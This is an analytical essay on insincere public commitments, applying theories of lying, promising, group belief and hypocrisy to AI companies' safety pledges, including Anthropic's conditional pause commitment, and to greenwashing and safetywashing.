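# Insincere Public Commitments: Their Ethics, and Whether Good Outcomes Can Justify Them

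## What makes a public commitment insincere

A public commitment is a public statement in which a speaker presents itself as bound to act in a certain way or hold certain values. Governments, universities, churches and companies all make them. For example, an airline announces that it will reach net-zero emissions by 2050, a clothing brand vows to keep child labour out of its suppliers' factories, or an AI developer publishes the level of danger at which it would stop training a system. A commitment is insincere when the speaker lacks the intention or belief it expresses. Most people think there is something wrong with making an insincere commitment, but it can also do some good, for instance if others hold the speaker to it or copy it in earnest. People disagree about whether that good can ever make up for the insincerity. Part of the disagreement arises because people use "insincere" both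 for speakers who don't mean what they say and for speakers who don't do what they said they would.

### Reports, pledges and professions of value

An AI company might make three kinds of statement on its website. "We test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons" is a claim about present practice. It is true or false on the day the company publishes it, and an outsider with enough access could check. "We will stop training any model that passes this danger threshold" is a pledge about future conduct, and an outsider can't verify that day whether the company will keep it. "We put safety before profit" is a claim about the company's values. It names no particular act, so hardly any single act could refute it, and a company can comfortably say it without meaning it.

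These sentences also express different states of mind. *Straight talk* (Eriksson, 2009), a study of what philosophers mean by sincerity, starts from the philosopher John Searle's list: an assertion expresses a belief, a promise or pledge expresses an intention, and thanks express gratitude. A profession of value fits the list less neatly. It seems to express a standing attitude, something like a readiness to give safety weight when doing so costs money. Companies often prefer sentences that can be read as a report, a pledge or a profession of value, such as "We are committed to the responsible development of AI." A company challenged on one reading can then claim it meant another.

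Pledges also differ in how tightly they bind. Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, distinguishes reporting an intention, avowing it and promising. Someone who merely reports an intention, as if observing himself from outside, has two excuses if he later fails to act: he changed his mind, or he misread it. If he avows the intention ("I'll be there"), he can't claim to have misread his mind, because he was making it up rather than observing it. If he promises, he can't plead a change of mind either. Giving up these excuses makes it harder to excuse going back on his word, and so makes his word more credible, which is why people bother to promise at all. On this scale, "it is our current intention to pause" is much less binding than "we promise to pause", though both may get the same headline.

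### Sincerity and keeping

A pledge is sincere or insincere when it is made, whether or not the speaker later keeps it. On what Eriksson calls the orthodox view, a speaker is sincere if and only if he has the state of mind that his words express, so a sincere pledge requires an intention to do the thing pledged.

Suppose an AI company publishes a pledge to stop training any model that tests show could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, until adequate safeguards are in place. Two years later, a model reaches that threshold. The story can go four ways.

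| | Kept | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | The directors meant to stop, and they stop. | The directors meant to stop. By now a rival is weeks ahead and money is short, and they vote to carry on. |
| Insincere | The directors wrote the pledge to calm legislators and planned to ignore it. When the moment comes, staff threaten to resign and journalists are calling, so they stop. | The directors planned to ignore the pledge, and they ignore it. |

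Outsiders usually see only whether the company kept its pledge, and they can't reliably infer from that whether the pledge was sincere. The case of an insincere pledge that the company keeps matters most for the argument about good outcomes, because the public gets the whole benefit of the pause even though the directors intended none of it.

The model may also never reach the threshold, in which case the company neither keeps nor breaks its pledge, and an honest company looks the same as a dishonest one indefinitely. A board might be convinced that none of its models will come near the threshold, but privately agree to carry on if one does. The directors honestly believe that the company will never train a model past the threshold. Their pledge is still insincere, because it expresses an intention to stop there, and they have only a prediction that the company won't get that far. Many people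 would call the pledge a lie, and Marsili (2016) argues in *Lying by Promising* that insincere promises are lies.

### Whose mind counts

So far, "the directors" have all shared the same view. A real company might have a founder who believes strongly in the pledge, a safety team that drafted it, a sales department that has never read it and a board that regards it as public relations. This raises the question of whether a company so divided can intend anything.

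Pettit thinks a company can be an agent, by which he means anything that has purposes, forms a reliable picture of its surroundings and acts on both. A small robot that finds fallen bottles and sets them upright would qualify. Companies qualify through their decision-making structure and, unlike the robot, can speak for themselves through spokespersons their own rules authorise. When the proper officers sign a loan agreement, their signing settles what the company intends, so dissident shareholders can't object afterwards that the officers got its intention wrong.

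This seems right as an account of why a pledge binds a company, but it would not work as an account of sincerity. If an authorised statement were enough to give a company the intention it announces, no authorised pledge could be insincere. Pettit sets deception aside for simplicity, so he isn't committed to that result, but we still need an account of insincerity. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has pressed a similar objection about belief, which Dunn, in a review of her *The Epistemology of Groups*, finds compelling. If a board could make its company believe that cigarettes are safe just by agreeing to accept the claim, Philip Morris would too easily escape the charge that it lied when it told smokers so.

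Lackey therefore holds that a group believes something if a significant percentage of its operative members, those with authority over the matter at hand, believe it and their grounds, put together, don't seriously conflict. Hormio (2022), in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*, works with a similar account and points out that who counts as operative changes with the subject. She imagines an oil company whose scientists confirm climate science in an internal report. The board, for ideological reasons, sincerely believes the science is a hoax and buys a newspaper advertisement that calls it unreliable. The scientists are the operative members on whether the science is sound, while the board is operative only on what to do about it. Hormio concludes that the advertisement is a lie, even though the directors who approved it believed what it said.

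That verdict is hard to accept, because it implies a lie without a liar. One could reasonably say instead that the board was culpable for ignoring its own experts. The division of labour is useful either way. In the case of the danger threshold, the safety researchers are the operative members on whether the model has reached it. On whether training will stop, the operative members are those who can order it to stop. If they don't intend to, the pledge is insincere, even if the safety team firmly believes in it. The founder's conviction matters in proportion to the founder's power. Hormio allows that a minority can settle what a group thinks if the hierarchy is steep enough, as two founding members might in a band of five.

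Lackey's condition about grounds raises a further problem for boards. Dunn describes Lackey's example of a university department that unanimously wants to hire one candidate, half because they think she is the best researcher and half because they think she is the worst and hope she will ruin the place. Lackey denies that the department has a belief about who is best, since no one could say whether new evidence of the candidate's talent supports that belief or undermines it. Dunn answers that milder differences of this kind are very common, and that a strict rule would leave groups with very few beliefs. He is probably right about belief, but differences in grounds can matter in practice for a pledge. If half the board supports a pause because they fear the weapon and half because they expect the pledge to win government contracts, their agreement may not last once the contracts are signed.

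*Belief beyond groups* argues that no group can literally believe anything, because belief requires integration in a consciousness. This matters little here, because a sceptic about group belief can still ask what the people with power over the training run had decided to do, and whether they had arranged the company so that it would happen.

### The company that never asked, and the one that changed its mind

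Suppose the communications department copies the pledge from a competitor, the board approves it along with a dozen other items, and nobody asks what the company would do at the threshold. Nobody plans to deceive anyone, but on the orthodox view the pledge is still insincere because the company lacks the intention to keep it. Philosophers use the term "bullshit" for speech that serves some purpose of the speaker's without regard to the facts, and Hormio follows Lackey in distinguishing group bullshit from group lies. That distinction does little to excuse the company, since nobody there had decided to stop, and anyone who reads "we will stop" assumes that somebody has.

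Sincerity is harder to judge when speakers deceive themselves. The directors may say and believe that they would stop, while all their habits suggest otherwise. Eriksson discusses a man who wrongly believes that he likes cherries and says that he does. On the orthodox view he is not sincere, which seems unfair to him. The philosopher Michael Ridge instead counts a speaker as sincere if he believes he has the state of mind that he takes his words to express. On Eriksson's own proposal, sincerity depends on what the speaker is trying to communicate, and sometimes also requires proper justification for saying it.

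That last requirement applies rather well to companies. A man talking about cherries needs little justification, but a board with lawyers, minutes and financial forecasts can find out what a six-month halt would cost and whether the company could survive one. Directors who never looked are hardly entitled to an unqualified "we will". Without some such requirement, they could avoid the charge of insincerity by not finding out. Megan Hyska, in *On group lies and lying to oneself* (2023), argues that Lackey's account makes groups especially prone to lack self-knowledge, and that this may let them escape the charge of lying.

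Suppose a company meant its pledge to pause, but three years later new directors drop the plan because they decide a pause would only hand the lead to less careful rivals. The original pledge was still sincere, but the company may not be free to drop it. In Pettit's terms, a change of mind excuses someone who said "we intend to" but not someone who promised. If the directors announce the change and explain it, they go back on their word openly, but if they leave the old pledge on the website, they keep making it to every visitor without intending to honour it, and the commitment becomes insincere. Hormio's condition for honest statements by organisations is a reasonable test here. It allows an organisation to reverse itself, even radically, as long as it gives a coherent rationale, such as new evidence or an admission that it used to be wrong.

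### Evidence of what a company means

Since nobody can look into a boardroom's collective head, the evidence is indirect, and some of it is much better than the rest.

- Internal documents from the time of the pledge are the most telling. Examples would be minutes in which directors discuss the pledge purely as messaging, or a training schedule with no room in it for a pause. Outsiders rarely see them without a lawsuit or a leak.
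- Authority is easier to check. Somebody must have the power to halt a training run, and it matters whether the executives who want the product launched can overrule or dismiss that person.
- Budgets matter mainly for the tests. A company that doesn't pay to measure the threshold can't stop at it.
- Lobbying is suggestive. A company that pledges to stop and then fights a law that would oblige it to stop has some explaining to do, although it may have honest objections to the particular bill.

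When a statement turns out to be false, Hormio would also look at how wide the gap was between what the organisation knew and what it said, and how often it repeated the statement. A single false statement may come from confusion, particularly in a young organisation whose aims haven't settled, but confusion can't explain years of repeating a statement that the organisation's own reports contradict. She is also suspicious of organisations that choose their evidence, for example by hiring a consultant to answer a question so narrow that only one answer is possible.

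Much of this evidence shows decoupling more directly than it shows insincerity. Decoupling means that an organisation formally adopts a policy but carries on its daily practice as before. The directors may have meant the policy and then failed to fund it, or middle managers may have ignored it. If the directors knew that practice never changed, that is strong evidence that they didn't mean the policy. If the policy worked for two years and then decayed, neglect is the more likely explanation.

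### Greenwashing, ethics washing and safetywashing

Campaigners and researchers usually speak of "washing" rather than insincerity, using a family of words derived from "whitewash". The oldest of the three relevant here is greenwashing, which means giving a misleadingly good impression of an organisation's environmental conduct. *Defining Greenwashing* (Spaniol, Danilova-Jensen et al., 2024) traces the term to a 1986 essay about a hotel chain by Jay Westerveld, a journalist and environmental activist. The hotels urged guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment, but Westerveld thought they wanted to reduce their laundry bill.

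Ethics washing is the use of ethical language or institutions to look responsible without being constrained by them. The term took hold in debates about AI. In *Digital ethicswashing* (2024), Schultz, Conti and Seele describe misleading communication that creates an impression of ethical AI with no substantive ethical theory, argument or application behind it. They date its prominence to 2019, when the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had sat on the panel that developed the European Union's AI guidelines, harshly criticised them. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026), Harcourt compares ethics washing to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor.

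Safetywashing means misleading people about how safe an AI product is, or about how much a company or project does for safety. Adam Scholl proposed the word in *Safetywashing* (2022), although one commenter remembered hearing it among AI ethics researchers in 2018. Scholl compared it to the oil company Chevron's promotion of a two-acre butterfly preserve it owned in California. By his account, Chevron spent little on the preserve's upkeep and many millions on television advertisements about it, though he warned that his source for the figures was hostile to the company. His AI example was a start-up that set out to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence".

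Definitions of washing differ on whether it requires an intent to mislead. Spaniol and colleagues distilled 79 scholarly definitions of greenwashing into six requirements, including deceptive intent. The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, also treats ethics washing as intentional, defining it as "feigning" ethical consideration. However, Koch and Denner (2025) collected 646 definitions of greenwashing from 332 articles and found that only 11.1% explicitly mention intent, while 38.9% centre on a gap between what organisations claim and what they do. Their own definition leaves intent out. More scholars probably have intent in mind than the 11.1% suggests, since 38.4% of the definitions give greenwashing a purpose, such as building a favourable image, which implies that it is deliberate.

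The case for requiring intent is that "greenwashing" is an accusation, and companies make honest mistakes. Spaniol and colleagues also worry that if people use the word loosely, the public will assume that every company does it and stop caring. But they concede that deceptive intent is often difficult to prove, because companies often overcommit and fall short. At one point they rely on the assumption that companies are rational actors who know how well founded their own statements are. A company that never asked itself whether its statements were well founded is a counterexample. And a customer who buys the wrong product, or a legislator who shelves a bill, is misled to the same degree whatever the company intended.

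It seems better to treat washing and insincerity as separate. Washing concerns the impression an audience gets, and insincerity concerns the speaker's mind, so a company can be guilty of either without the other. Scholl himself allows that people who earnestly care put up some of those hotel towel signs, and he guesses that the signs do slightly more good than harm. Some writers on AI safety go further and apply "safetywashing" to researchers inside AI companies who believe in their work, if the company's incentives have pushed that work towards conclusions that suit it. They still hold these researchers responsible, arguing that sincere work gives the company as much cover as cynical work does.

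The more broadly "safetywashing" is defined, the more its use depends on agreement about what counts as real safety work. People agree much less about that than about carbon emissions, which anyone with the right instruments can measure. A researcher who finds the arguments for human extinction from AI flimsy, and works on biased or abusive chatbots instead, sincerely believes she is making AI safer. If her employer features her in its advertisements, colleagues who think extinction is the main danger may well accuse it of safetywashing.

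## Lying and false promises

A company that pledges to stop training dangerous models, with no intention of stopping, has been dishonest, but it is less clear whether it has lied. The statement "We test every new model" can be an ordinary lie because it makes a factual claim. A promise does something other than claim a fact, and some philosophers have held that nobody can lie by making one. The question matters in practice because a company with good lawyers can often mislead the public without saying anything false.

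### The traditional definition of lying

Philosophers disagree about how to define lying, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) starts from a traditional definition with four conditions:

- The speaker makes a statement, using words or other conventional signs. Someone who wears a police uniform without being a police officer may deceive people, but he doesn't lie to them.
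- The speaker believes that the statement is false.
- The speaker addresses it to another person. A general audience counts, so a company can lie in a magazine advertisement.
- The speaker intends that person to believe the statement.

A lie doesn't have to be false. In a short story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is untrue, but the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional definition, the prisoner has lied. If insincere pledges can be lies, a company that makes one and later keeps it under pressure has also lied.

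A promise fits these conditions badly. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin held that saying "I promise" performs an act, much like saying "I bet". Someone who says "I promise to stop" has promised, so he has said nothing false even if he plans to carry on. In a lecture that Marsili quotes, Austin called such a promise "perhaps misleading, probably deceitful and doubtless wrong", but not a lie. A promise also expresses an intention, whereas the traditional definition concerns only what the speaker believes.

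### How a promise can be a lie

Marsili answers that anyone who promises to do something also asserts that they will do it. If I promise to feed the walrus, I can't withdraw the assertion that I will feed it without also withdrawing the promise. By contrast, "I ate three bananas" only suggests that I ate no more than three. If I ate six, what I said is still true, and I can withdraw the suggestion. So a promise includes a statement, which the speaker may believe to be false.

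Corporate pledges tend to use the words "we will" rather than "we promise that we will". A company may prefer this wording because it sounds less binding, but it makes an insincere pledge easier to call a lie, since Marsili treats "I will do it" as an assertion outright.

If every promise comes with an assertion, a promise can be insincere in two ways. The speaker may not intend to do what he promises, or he may believe he won't do it. Marsili thinks either is enough to make the promise a lie. As evidence, he points out that "I promise to pick you up at six, but I don't believe I will" sounds just as absurd as "I promise to pick you up at six, but I don't intend to."

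For a promise to be a lie, Marsili in some places requires an intention *not* to keep it, and in others only the lack of an intention to keep it. The difference matters for a company that never asked what it would do at its danger threshold, because it intends neither to stop nor to carry on. Its pledge is a lie on the looser wording, which Marsili uses in his final definition.

Marsili then tested the definition on native English speakers. In his first experiment, 166 US residents recruited online each read one of four short stories in which a man called Coco makes Baba a promise. In two of the stories, Coco promises not to drink at a party. In the other two, he is a mechanic who promises to repair Baba's car by next week. Each reader then said whether Coco had lied.

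| Promise | What Coco has in mind | Readers who called it a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Not to drink | He intends to drink and is almost certain he'll find something. | 38 of 40 |
| Not to drink | He intends to drink but is almost certain the hosts serve no alcohol. | 40 of 44 |
| To repair the car | He doesn't intend to repair it and is almost certain he won't. | 39 of 41 |
| To repair the car | He intends to try but is almost certain the damage is too serious. | 30 of 41 |

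A second experiment, with 104 people, used a seven-point scale instead of a yes-or-no question, in case readers had wanted to give a less definite answer. In each of the two mixed cases, where Coco lacked only the intention or only the belief, more than four in five still placed his promise on the "lie" side of the midpoint. In a third experiment, 55 people answered separate questions about whether Coco had said something deceptive and whether he had lied. About nine in ten called each mixed case a lie, but participants could answer yes to both questions, so they didn't have to choose between the two descriptions.

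These are small samples, and the stories concern private promises between two people. Still, the second drinking story closely resembles the case of a board that secretly plans to train past its danger threshold but honestly expects that no model will get there. Coco also expects to keep his promise, yet nine in ten readers called him a liar. The story also fits poorly with the traditional definition, because Coco deceives Baba only about what he intends, not about what will happen at the party. The law of promissory fraud rests on a similar idea, that a promise can misrepresent the speaker's present state of mind.

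### Doubts about keeping a promise

Speakers are often unsure whether they will keep a promise, and it would be harsh to call all of them liars. In the blog post *Sincerity and promises*, Pruss (2020) uses two cases to argue that neither intention nor belief is necessary for sincerity. In one, a man borrows a microscope and promises to return it on request. He knows that the request will remind him of his promise and that he will then keep it, so he doesn't bother to form an intention. One reader seems right to reply that the man must already have the intention, or he wouldn't be so confident that the reminder would work.

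In the other, better case, a drinker promises a friend that he will stop. He has broken this promise so often that he doesn't believe he'll keep it, and the friend knows his record. He does intend to stop, and he makes the promise because it improves his chances. Pruss concludes that someone who makes a promise normally takes on an obligation and also testifies that he will act. Because the friend knows the record, the drinker takes on the obligation without giving the testimony. But he still implies that he intends to stop, so he deceives his friend if he has no such intention.

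A company therefore can't excuse an insincere pledge by claiming that it deceives nobody because nobody believes corporate pledges. At most, public cynicism keeps the pledge from conveying that the company will act. The pledge still conveys that the company intends to, and some people will believe it does.

Liberman, in *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty*, gives the fullest account of when someone in doubt may promise. She sets four conditions: the promise must be for something morally permissible, it must not deceive, the speaker must make it in good faith, and he must have a realistic view of his own abilities. She defines good faith as a commitment firm enough that the speaker would keep it even if a better offer came along. If you promise to come to my party but would skip it for a cooler one, you are not promising in good faith, even though you now intend to come.

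For Liberman, whether a doubtful promise meets the last two conditions depends on where the doubt comes from. In her example, a farmer promises his daughter that she will have the farm. If he worries that the government will seize the land for a highway, his doubt is external and doesn't weaken his commitment, so he may promise as long as his daughter knows about the highway. If he worries that his friends will jeer at him for leaving a farm to a woman and that he will give in and leave it to his son, his doubt is internal, and Liberman thinks it rules out the promise. Either he isn't firmly committed, or he is committed but has an unrealistic view of his own strength of will.

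An AI company has doubts of both kinds. Its directors may wonder whether anyone will invent a reliable test for the danger that would require them to stop, or whether a government will order them to continue. They can still make the pledge if they disclose these doubts. But if they suspect that they would vote to continue once a rival was weeks ahead, the doubt is internal, because it concerns their own resolve. Liberman adds that the more a promise matters to its recipients, the less internal doubt is acceptable, which sets a high standard for a pledge about biological weapons.

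Pruss's drinker suggests that her rule is too strict in general, since his promise seems fine even though his doubt is entirely internal. Liberman sets aside promises that themselves strengthen the speaker's resolve, and some corporate pledges may do this by giving the safety team something to point to in an argument with the sales department. But the drinker's friend knows the risk. Few communications departments would approve the equivalent corporate announcement, which would have to say that the company intends to stop, isn't sure it will manage to, and would like the public to hold it to its word.

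Liberman advises removing the doubt by other means. Carmen Trutanich, campaigning to be Los Angeles city attorney in 2008, promised not to seek higher office during his term, and to take out a full-page newspaper advertisement reading "I AM A LIAR" if he did. He ran for district attorney in 2012 and never placed the advertisement. Liberman suggests that he should have paid the newspaper in advance and authorized it to print the advertisement if he broke his promise. A company could do something similar by giving an outside body the power to halt its training runs.

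### "If our competitors do the same"

A company that doubts its resolve can also make its promise conditional. For an AI company, the obvious condition is that its competitors do the same. Liberman is wary of this solution. When a promise's condition isn't met, the promiser has no obligation, just as someone who promised a picnic if the sun shone owes nobody an apology when it rains. She imagines a candidate who promises to refuse corporate donations provided she can win re-election without them. Voters gain little from this promise because it binds the candidate only when refusing is easy. Competition is probably the strongest temptation to break a promise to pause, so a competitor clause tends to cancel the pledge when the public most needs it.

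The clause has a serious defence, however. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, has argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the argument from the company's policy. If the argument is correct, a reckless rival gives the company a moral reason to continue as well as a commercial one. Liberman accepts that a more important duty can excuse someone from a promise, as when a candidate misses a rally to take an injured cyclist to hospital. But here the moral and commercial reasons arise together and support the same decision, so outsiders can't tell which one moved the directors, and the directors may not know either.

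Unlike an unconditional pledge, a conditional one can also offer rivals a deal. For the offer to be honest, the company must be willing to stop if the others do. The company should also say which competitors count, what they would have to do, and who decides whether they have done it. A company that means its offer has good reason to support rules that bind everyone, since they would satisfy its condition. If the directors chose the condition because they were sure it would never hold, their pledge might be sincere in a narrow sense, but they would still mislead anyone who expected it to restrain the company.

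Conditions also need to be as visible as the pledge. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, twenty AI companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below set thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this a strong pre-commitment, and the wording makes no exception for a company whose rivals continue. Anthropic's own policy did have one. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. It concedes that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

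Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the sirens. Liberman uses him as an example of someone who rightly didn't rely on a promise, because he knew that his resolve would fail. A policy that a company can revise by itself binds it much less tightly than the rope bound Odysseus. The third version of Anthropic's policy is at least plainer about this. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it separates what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and some of those recommendations had previously appeared as unilateral commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a later version, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A weaker pledge with a visible condition can be more honest than a stronger one with a condition that few people noticed.

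### Misleading without lying

To palter, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, is to try to deceive someone with a true statement. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with him last night. Mary has paltered, but on the traditional definition she hasn't lied. A company can palter about a pledge in the same way. When asked whether it would halt a dangerous training run, it might truthfully reply that it has published a detailed policy on dangerous capabilities, though the policy may not commit it to anything.

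Vague wording makes paltering easy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examines the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, which are their published policies on which risks they test for and what they will do if those risks reach set thresholds. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Thresholds are often defined by words like "severe", without measurable criteria. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. As a result, outsiders have trouble telling whether a company has kept its commitments.

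"We may consider pausing" is true of almost any company whatever it later does, so it could hardly be a lie. It needn't be misleading either. Stelling and colleagues allow that discretion may be pragmatic when the technology is so uncertain, and a board that doesn't know what it would do ought to say something vague. The wording becomes misleading when the company presents it as a firm commitment, or doesn't correct journalists and legislators who do. If the company repeatedly fails to correct a flattering misreading, that is fairly good evidence that it wanted people to read it that way.

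Careful drafting may protect a company from accusations of lying less than its lawyers hope. *Lying and Insincerity*, Marsili's survey of the field, describes growing evidence that ordinary people don't separate lying from misleading where philosophers expected, at the boundary between what a speaker says and what he implies. Some linguists would count at least some false implications as lies.

Bullshit, a term that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt brought into the study of deception, is harder to classify. Marsili explains that whether it is a kind of lying depends on how much disbelief a lie requires. The bullshitter lies if it is enough that he doesn't believe what he says, but not if he must think it probably false. Marsili proposes that a speaker is insincere when he is more confident that his statement is false than that it is true, though the boundary is blurred where he is about equally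 confident of each. On this proposal, a bullshitter who has formed no view isn't lying.

"We put safety before profit" is often bullshit in this sense, since nobody at the company has checked whether it's true. A pledge is different because it concerns the speaker's own plans. A politician who says that a foreign country has secret weapons, without having looked into it, is careless about a fact that may be hard to discover. A company that says "we will stop" without having decided to is careless about what it intends to do, so it can't defend itself by saying it hadn't thought about it, because that admits the carelessness.

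### Why an insincere promise still binds

Almost everyone agrees that an insincere promise is still a real promise and binds the person who makes it. If a secret reservation cancelled the obligation, only honest people would be bound by their promises. The speaker is bound on most of the main theories of promising, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) surveys, but the theories differ on why and on whom the insincere promise wrongs.

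In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a man who needs money and borrows it by promising to repay, though he knows that he won't. Kant tests the man's principle by imagining it as a universal law that everyone in need follows. The man's plan would then fail, because lenders would laugh at such promises and he would get no money. His plan works only if other people don't behave as he does. The same is true of a board that pledges restraint only to calm legislators, because if every company did this, legislators would stop believing such pledges.

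Critics have long complained that the result depends on how one words the principle. A principle narrow enough to fit only one company in one year could become universal without destroying anyone's trust. Kant's other argument avoids this problem. The borrower uses the lender merely as a means, because the lender can't possibly agree to a scheme that works only if he doesn't know about it. Likewise, legislators who shelve a bill in exchange for a pledge can't have agreed to accept an insincere one. On this argument, the company wrongs them as soon as it makes the pledge, and keeping the pledge later doesn't undo the wrong.

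T. M. Scanlon, a contemporary American philosopher, bases the duty to keep a promise on assurance. His principle is roughly that if I know you want to be assured that I will do something, and I deliberately lead you to expect it in order to assure you, and we both understand all this, then I must do it unless you release me or I have some special justification. This applies whether or not I ever meant to do it, so an insincere company is as bound as a sincere one. If the company fails to act, it wrongs the people it assured, even if they suffer no other loss.

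Scanlon's view has trouble with speakers whom nobody believes. He discusses a "profligate pal" who has broken so many promises that his friend expects nothing from the next one. If the duty to keep a promise comes from the expectation it creates, the pal seems to have no duty. A company could then free itself from its pledges by acquiring a bad enough reputation, which can't be right. David Owens's theory handles this better. Owens holds that a promise gives its recipient authority over what the speaker does, and that people value this authority for its own sake as well as for helping them predict what others will do. So a recipient can have the right to demand that a promise be kept without expecting that it will be.

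On practice views, promising is a social institution with rules, like a game. John Rawls held that anyone who takes advantage of a just practice of promising by making a promise owes it to the other participants to follow the rules. An insincere promiser is a free rider on the trust that other people's honesty has built up. Scanlon raised two objections to practice views. The first uses a case, described in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, in which two strangers from different societies stand on opposite banks of a river, each with the other's lost weapon at his feet. It seems that they could promise to return the weapons without sharing any institution. The second is that a broken promise primarily wrongs the person who received it, and only secondarily everyone who relies on promises, so practice views are wrong about who the main victim is. Ronquist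 argues in *Conventionalism and the Wrong of Promise Breaking* that a practice view can meet this second objection.

Scanlon's objection about the victim is persuasive for promises between friends, but much weaker for a company's pledge to the public. The company may not have let down any single person, but it has made honest companies' pledges less credible, and the practice view explains their complaint well.

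### Whether the public can receive a promise

A promise normally has a recipient, who can accept it, insist on it or waive it. The philosopher Stephen Darwall compares a promise to a gift, which you can't give to someone who refuses it. When a company posts a pledge on its website, it is hard to say who the recipient is. Most people have never heard of the pledge, and nobody could release the company from it on everyone's behalf.

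Liberman meets the same problem with campaign promises. She answers that voters accept a candidate's promises by electing the candidate, and can release the politician later by declining to re-elect. Companies don't stand for election, so the nearest equivalents to voters are people who gave the company something because of its pledge, such as an engineer who turned down a rival's offer or a legislator who dropped a bill. Judith Jarvis Thomson's theory fits their case well, since she treats a promise as an invitation to rely on the speaker and holds that breaking it wrongs people only if they lose something by it. Hallie Liberto argues that acceptance can come after the obligation already exists, which would allow an engineer who joins three years later to accept the pledge too.

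Perhaps a public pledge doesn't need a recipient. Kyle Fruh argues that oaths, such as those that doctors swear, bind the speaker without being promises to anybody. A company's pledge that "We will not build this" could be such an oath. The difficulty with this view is that either nobody has the standing to release the company from its oath, or the company can release itself. Thomas Hobbes thought that a person bound only to himself isn't bound at all, because whoever can bind can also release.

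After Anthropic published the third version of its policy, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* to what extent the company had broken promises. The answer may differ from person to person. An employee who joined because of the earlier commitments, after hearing colleagues describe them as firm, can reasonably claim that the company promised him something. A stranger who had read the clause about competitors has a much weaker claim. The charge of lying is simpler in this respect because a lie requires only an audience, so a company that never meant its pledge can lie to the whole public even if it made a promise to only a few hundred people.

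## Hypocrisy as a false signal

When a company breaks its own safety pledge, critics often call it a hypocrite before finding out whether it lied. Hypocrisy is a mismatch between the standards a speaker professes and the speaker's conduct or real attitudes, and calling someone a hypocrite is always a criticism. A company can be a hypocrite without lying. Its directors may sincerely believe that it is wrong to train models past a certain danger threshold, say so in public, and do it anyway. It is harder to explain what is wrong with this than what is wrong with a lie. If the training was wrong, it was wrong regardless of what the directors had said, and what they said was sensible.

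### Objecting to neither the words nor the deeds

*The Function of Hypocrisy Norms* (Jeffers and Schaefer, *Utilitas*, 2025) uses two cases to show that judgements of hypocrisy differ from most other moral judgements. Al Gore, the former US vice-president, campaigns against climate change but has a large house that uses a lot of energy. The people who attack him for this are mostly on the right and normally see nothing wrong with large houses. József Szájer was a leading member of the Hungarian party Fidesz, which opposes gay rights. When he turned out to have attended a gay orgy, the harshest criticism came from the left, where few people object to gay sex.

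Normally, good and bad add up:

overall judgement = judgement of the words + judgement of the deeds

A shoplifter who speaks up for human rights is, if anything, slightly better than one who doesn't. Now suppose you think eating meat is acceptable (a score of 0) and praising veganism is admirable (+1). A meat-eater who praises veganism should then score +1, but most people would think less of him than of a meat-eater who kept quiet. Jeffers and Schaefer call this non-additivity. They also call such judgements content-independent, because people condemn the mismatch between words and deeds whatever they think of either.

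People probably react the same way to broken safety pledges. Suppose two AI companies train equally dangerous models, but only one had pledged not to. Many people will be angrier with the company that made the pledge, although it did nothing worse than its rival and at least said the right thing. One explanation is that the pledge misled people who relied on it to predict how the company would behave.

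### How people judge hypocrites

*We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes five studies, published in 2017, in which the psychologists Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand tested this explanation. In the first, 619 people each read four stories online, about an athlete taking performance-enhancing drugs, a student cheating on a take-home chemistry exam, an employee missing a deadline on a team project and a hiking-club member having an affair. In each story, someone condemned the behaviour during a conversation. The researchers varied whether the speaker was the character participants would later rate, and whether participants learned how that character had behaved.

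Participants rated a character more favourably for condemning the behaviour, but only if they didn't know how the character behaved. They seem to have treated condemnation as evidence of good conduct when they had nothing better to go on. The other four studies compared condemnation with other things that a character might say:

- Condemning bad behaviour improved a character's reputation more than saying outright that he or she didn't engage in it.
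- Participants thought less of someone who condemned illegal music downloads and then made them than of someone who falsely denied making them.
- Some characters were "honest hypocrites", who condemned a behaviour but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. Participants rated them no worse than people who did the same thing and condemned nobody.
- If the hypocrite instead admitted to an unrelated but equally serious wrong, participants didn't forgive the hypocrisy.

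The result about honest hypocrites is the most informative. Like an ordinary hypocrite, an honest hypocrite fails to practise what he preaches and does what he thinks is wrong, but he doesn't give a false impression of himself. If people disliked hypocrites for being inconsistent or weak-willed, they should dislike him too. The final study makes it unlikely that participants were simply rewarding candour. However, the gap between hypocrites and liars was small, so it is weak evidence that people hate hypocrisy more than lying.

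All of these stories were about private individuals. If the findings carry over to companies, an AI company would gain more trust by denouncing reckless rivals than by describing its own careful tests, and people would judge it more harshly if it turned out to be reckless itself.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

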